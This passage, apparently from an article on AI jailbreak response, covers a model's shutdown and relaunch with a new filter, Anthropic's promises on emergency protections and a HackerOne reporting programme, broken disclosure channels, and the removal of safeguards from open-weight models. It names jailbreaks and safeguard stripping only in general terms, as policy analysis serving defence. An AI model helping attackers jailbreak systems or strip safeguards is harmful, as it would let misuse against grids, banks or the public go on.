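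The public could use Fable 5 for less than four days before the shutdown, and the new filter arrived with the relaunch about two and a half weeks later. If Anthropic had kept the model running while it trained the filter, the gap might have stayed open several times as long. Switching a model off is the fastest repair, but it also takes the model away from people who were using it properly.

Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections immediately "upon confirmation of severity" for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The promise doesn't cover the time spent confirming a jailbreak's severity, which the company and the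 government disagreed about in June. A complete record would therefore give separate times for the first successful use, the first report, the decision about severity and the working repair, and the number of harmful answers delivered between them.

Researchers who find a jailbreak also need somewhere to report it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that the current arrangements don't work, and warns that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

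After a company suspends an attacker's account, the attacker still has any answers already received and may open another account. Companies can do even less about misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They can't see how people use downloaded copies, suspend the users or replace the copies with a safer version. Homeland Security News Wire reports that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, so releasing a dangerous one may be irreversible.
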